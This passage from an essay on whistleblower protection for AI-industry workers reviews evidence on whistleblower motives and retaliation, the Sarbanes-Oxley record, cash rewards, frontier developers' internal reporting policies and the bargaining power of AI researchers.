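| Had a moral motive, at least in part | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |
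| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Career benefited | 17–30% |
| Feared retaliation beforehand | 43–83% |
| Doubted that anyone would act | 40–83% |

The figure for moral motives may be too high, since whistleblowers have good reason to present themselves as selfless. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several people's accounts of each case. They also cite a study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers who had all filed lawsuits that could pay them. It found that their main motives were integrity, justice and altruism. The low figure for financial motives is weaker evidence, because only four of the 30 used a process that could have paid them.

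Only four people on the list of famous whistleblowers sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but two, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, were soon publicly identified. The share of all whistleblowers who want anonymity is probably much higher, because those who stay anonymous are less likely to appear on such a list.

The sample is also small. Seventeen of the 30 definitely suffered retaliation, but even if the sample were representative, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 39 to 73 percent.

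A bigger problem is that the study includes only people who spoke up and got attention. Beri and Baker looked for information about colleagues who had stayed silent, but found too little to publish. They also didn't compare workers with and without legal protection, so their data can't show that protection brings out more reports. The data do suggest that a law would have to overcome both fear of retaliation and doubt that anyone would act. The two were about equally common, and a ban on retaliation doesn't address the doubt.

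### How often employees uncover fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales avoided part of this problem in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009) by starting with the wrongdoing instead of the whistleblower. They used shareholder lawsuits to find 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, then read about 800 news articles per case to work out who had first exposed the alleged fraud.

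Employees exposed 17 percent of the frauds, compared with 10 percent for auditors and 7 percent for the SEC. The true figure for employees may be higher, because some may have secretly tipped off the reporters who got the credit. But others exposed most of the frauds, although some employees almost certainly knew about them.

In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, that person claimed to have been fired, pushed into quitting or given significantly different duties as a result of exposing the fraud. These allegations help explain why 45 percent of the employees who exposed a fraud didn't identify themselves.

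The study also contains a rare direct test of legal protection, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's ban on retaliation took effect in 2002, partway through the period studied. After the scandals that led to the act, the share of frauds exposed by auditors rose from 6 to 24 percent, and the SEC's share rose from 5 to 10 percent. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the new protection affected employees. They had only about two years of data from after the act, so they could have missed a modest effect, but probably not a large one.

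### The Sarbanes-Oxley record

One possible explanation is that employees who claimed the protection seldom won. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) examined every decision the Labor Department made under the act in its first three years. OSHA, which investigates the complaints first, found for the employee in 13 of the 361 cases it decided (3.6 percent). Employees who went on to the department's administrative judges won 6 of 93 cases.

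Most employees who lost never got a ruling on why their employer had punished them. About two-thirds of those who lost at OSHA, and 95 percent of those who lost before the judges, failed on legal grounds. Missing the 90-day deadline accounted for a third of the losses before the judges. Other employees worked for companies the law didn't cover, or had reported fraud in general instead of fraud against shareholders. In the cases that reached the question of the employer's reasons, employees won 10.7 percent at OSHA but 55.6 percent before the judges, though the judges reached that question in very few cases. Moberly concluded that OSHA had often misapplied the burden of proof.

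The record didn't improve quickly. By June 2010 the department had upheld 25 complaints and dismissed 1,066, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2010), a nonprofit news organization. Another 230 had ended in settlements, which OSHA wanted to count as successes. Counting them all that way raises the employees' success rate from about 2 percent to about 19 percent. But workers' lawyers said a settlement might bring only a letter of recommendation.

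Employers' lawyers had a different explanation, that most of the complaints were bad. One woman had used the fraud law to complain that she was fired for reporting a ventilation hazard. But OSHA also rejected some strong complaints, including one from Amy Stroupe, a fraud investigator at the bank BB&T who had uncovered a huge real estate Ponzi scheme. A judge later ruled that the bank had retaliated against her, and found its explanation for firing such a highly regarded employee "virtually unfathomable."

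In a letter of October 2010, printed in the River Cities' Reader (2010), Senators Leahy and Grassley blamed "many" of the more than 1,000 dismissals on narrow definitions that excluded private subsidiaries. Moberly's figures show that deadlines and other rules mattered as well, although the newspaper's introduction to the letter gives the impression that the exclusion was the reason for all the dismissals.

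California's law, SB 53, could run into the same problem. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act expressly mentioned contractors, subcontractors and agents of public companies, yet the department's judges refused to protect people who worked for them. SB 53 is narrower as written. Its new protections cover an employee only if she works for a frontier developer, has the right kind of job and reports either a danger from a catastrophic risk or a breach of the transparency act. A company's lawyers can dispute any of these three conditions before a judge hears why she lost her job. She would at least be in court rather than at OSHA, under a statute that judges must read liberally.

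The federal bill would send AI workers' complaints to the same department that handled the Sarbanes-Oxley cases. The bill's broad definition of an employer would remove one of the reasons workers lost those cases. But it would keep the 90-day deadline for complaints, which Congress has since doubled for Sarbanes-Oxley cases.

*Sarbanes-Oxley's Whistleblower Provisions* (Moberly, 2012), published a decade after the act passed, credited the act with inspiring many later laws and company hotlines, but found that whistleblowers had played no significant part in uncovering the 2008 financial crisis. Some mortgage industry employees had tried to report problems, but executives, regulators and law enforcement ignored them, which better protection against dismissal wouldn't have fixed.

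### Paying for information

The evidence for cash rewards is stronger. Under the federal False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 percent of the money it recovers. The government pays for much of American health care, so employees in that industry are more likely to qualify. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 percent of the health care frauds in their sample, compared with 14 percent in other industries. The gap remained after they allowed for other differences between industries. The successful claimants in their sample received an average of $46.7 million.

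Critics worry that such sums attract baseless claims, but an earlier version of the paper (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) found that rewards affected detection without increasing frivolous lawsuits. Rewards may also discourage fraud. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes a study in which audit fees fell by about 5 percent for companies exposed to state laws that pay people for reporting financial fraud, possibly because auditors thought fraud had become less likely. This evidence is indirect, since fees can fall for other reasons.

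Beri and Baker think AI whistleblowers should get more than the SEC's 10 to 30 percent, because they may give up lucrative careers. They acknowledge that experiments have produced mixed results on whether money weakens people's moral motives. They also warn that a very generous program could give companies an excuse to resist other rules, such as audits.

For AI, the main difficulty is that these rewards are a share of what the government recovers, which would often be nothing. The release in the tester's case was legal, so she would receive nothing even if she were entitled to 30 percent. Gitau and colleagues note that the federal bill covers some conduct that no other law penalizes. Even if a developer paid SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million, a share at the SEC's rates would be $100,000 to $300,000, well below the reported median annual pay of an Anthropic engineer.

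Larger fines would increase the rewards for reporting violations. For warnings about dangers that break no law, a government could pay a fixed sum from public funds if the warning proved useful. Officials would have to judge how useful each warning was, which is harder than calculating a percentage of a fine. If the company quickly fixed the problem, officials might never know how serious it had been. A reward could still be worth offering, but the tester would be unwise to give up her salary in the hope of getting one.

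### What the companies promise

Employees who discover a danger often go to their own company first. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) looked at six named whistleblowers in AI and technology and found that all had tried internal channels before going outside. In every case the company changed something afterward, though one company only updated some safety features and kept the product on the market. These are again people who became known for speaking out, so the cases don't show how often an internal complaint gets results.

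The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, reported in its July 2026 *AI Safety Index* that only two of nine leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had made a whistleblowing policy public. Anthropic's policy concerns violations of its safety framework. Google DeepMind and Meta described their policies in answers to a survey.

The institute scored the policies on 29 criteria, from anonymous reporting to appeals. Anthropic averaged 5.7 out of 10, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7, and none of the other five companies scored above 1. A company got zero on any criterion where the institute found no information, so a low score may reflect secrecy as much as a bad policy. The top-scoring companies did well on whom they protect and what staff may report, and worse on how they investigate. All nine got zero for measuring whether their whistleblowing systems work, though companies such as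 Microsoft and Siemens publish yearly statistics on theirs.

OpenAI was the first frontier developer to publish its policy, in October 2024, a few months after the scandal over its exit agreements. In January 2026 it replaced the three-page original with a thirteen-page version. According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the new version at least partly meets 8 of the group's 13 recommendations. OpenAI now promises to acknowledge a report within two business days, and treats AI safety as a separate category with its own reviewers. The policy also seems to let any employee use the anonymous channel for concerns under SB 53, which goes further than the law requires.

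AIWI still found serious gaps. The policy offers no appeal, leaves unclear how independent the compliance team is from the company's lawyers, and omits the monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires, though OpenAI may provide these anyway. It also doesn't establish that OpenAI's promise not to retaliate is legally binding beyond what statutes already require. AIWI therefore advises people with serious concerns to see a lawyer before reporting internally. It cites research showing that internal whistleblowers bring over 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal law. That doesn't prove internal reports are riskier, because far more people may report internally than externally.

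The Future of Life Institute's panel of reviewers thought that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba fell short of their whistleblowing policies. Meta, for example, used a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir, and she faces fines of $50,000 for each breach. Some complaints are weaker than they first appear, though. A British judge dismissed all the claims of a Google sales employee who said the company had punished her for whistleblowing.

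Google's score shows the limits of reviewing a company by questionnaire. The Future of Life Institute relied on Google's answers and gave it 9 out of 10 for stating that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements can't prevent safety whistleblowing. Three months after the Institute's index came out, Andreas Kirsch published the lifelong clause from his British contract with Google, which contained no exception for safety whistleblowing. Google's policy may well have included the exception, but an employee wouldn't have known that from reading her contract.

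The best evidence would come from employees. AIWI has designed an anonymous survey with Coventry University to find out whether staff at six developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, know how to raise a concern and what would stop them. AIWI plans to publish a report on the answers. Respondents may be unusually worried or unusually interested in whistleblowing, so the results may not represent all staff, but even a rough measure of employees' trust would be more informative than another score for a written policy.

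Some companies have been reluctant to show outsiders their whistleblowing policies. When AIWI campaigned for companies to publish them, one unnamed company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information.

### Whether anyone can act on a report

California's Attorney General has not published how many reports the office has received under SB 53. The first yearly summary is due from January 1, 2027. It would be most useful if it also included how many reports led to an investigation and how long the office took to respond, because employees who doubt that anyone will act need that information more than the total.

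The SEC's experience shows how easily a whistleblower office can fall behind. The agency received about 24,980 tips in fiscal 2024, and Beri and Baker cite an estimate that only 30 to 50 people sort them, or roughly 500 to 800 tips each. That year, 47 people received awards.

An AI office in California would probably get far fewer reports, since there are so few frontier developers, but it would have more trouble understanding them. An official who received the tester's warning would have to decide whether the model's instructions could really help somebody make a weapon, and a lawyer who usually handles consumer fraud can't do that alone. The Attorney General's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in suggests that the office can take on a complicated AI case, but that incident was already public, and a confidential warning about something that hasn't happened yet is harder to assess. Other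 offices that want such reports, including New York's Attorney General, have the same problem.

Other parts of government do have this expertise. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested its GPT-5.5 model for biological and cyber capabilities. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so it probably counts as a federal authority under SB 53, and the tester could send her results there. But CAISI isn't an enforcement agency. California would do well to arrange for its officials to get technical advice from people like CAISI's testers, under rules that protect the whistleblower's identity.

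Beri and Baker also suggest a body that advises employees before they report, including on whether they have reasonable cause. This could help people who aren't sure what a test result means or whether the law covers them. Stress can also affect employees' judgment, and half of the 26 whistleblowers in the pharmaceutical study reported health problems such as insomnia and panic attacks.

### Bargaining power instead of law

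Some people think AI researchers hardly need a statute. The blog Astral Codex Ten argued in the fall of 2026 that because so few people can do this work, a company would want to negotiate if a dozen of its top researchers threatened to leave, regardless of the law. Federal labor law already protects two or more employees who act together over their working conditions. The blog suggests researchers could use this protection to demand outside audits, better-staffed safety teams or protection for whistleblowers.

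Competition for staff and public pressure do seem to give AI researchers some protection. Sam Altman has said that Meta offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and a company that expects such offers has good reason to keep its researchers happy. OpenAI also gave up its exit agreements within days under public pressure, without a court order. Yet in October it dismissed safety researchers, including two who had led well-known work on monitoring AI systems.

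The argument is also stronger for a group making an open demand than for one person with confidential information. The tester can't organize her colleagues around a confidential result without telling them about it. If she complains first and a newspaper later gets the story, her managers will suspect her. Astral Codex Ten itself warns that companies check how often each employee opened a leaked document.

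Many other people who see dangers have much less bargaining power than a star researcher. Program managers and contractors hired for three months to attack a model are easier to replace. A highly skilled engineer on a visa may be unable to risk 60 days without a sponsor. An outside evaluator's staff can't threaten to quit the developer, because they don't work there. Labor law doesn't protect all of these people either, because it excludes independent contractors and supervisors.

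Even the researchers may not keep their bargaining power for long. Astral Codex Ten urges them to act soon because AI could start to make them obsolete as early as 2027. If a company no longer needs its researchers to build the next model, it won't worry much about their threats to resign, so the few people still checking that model for dangers will need legal protection more than their predecessors did.
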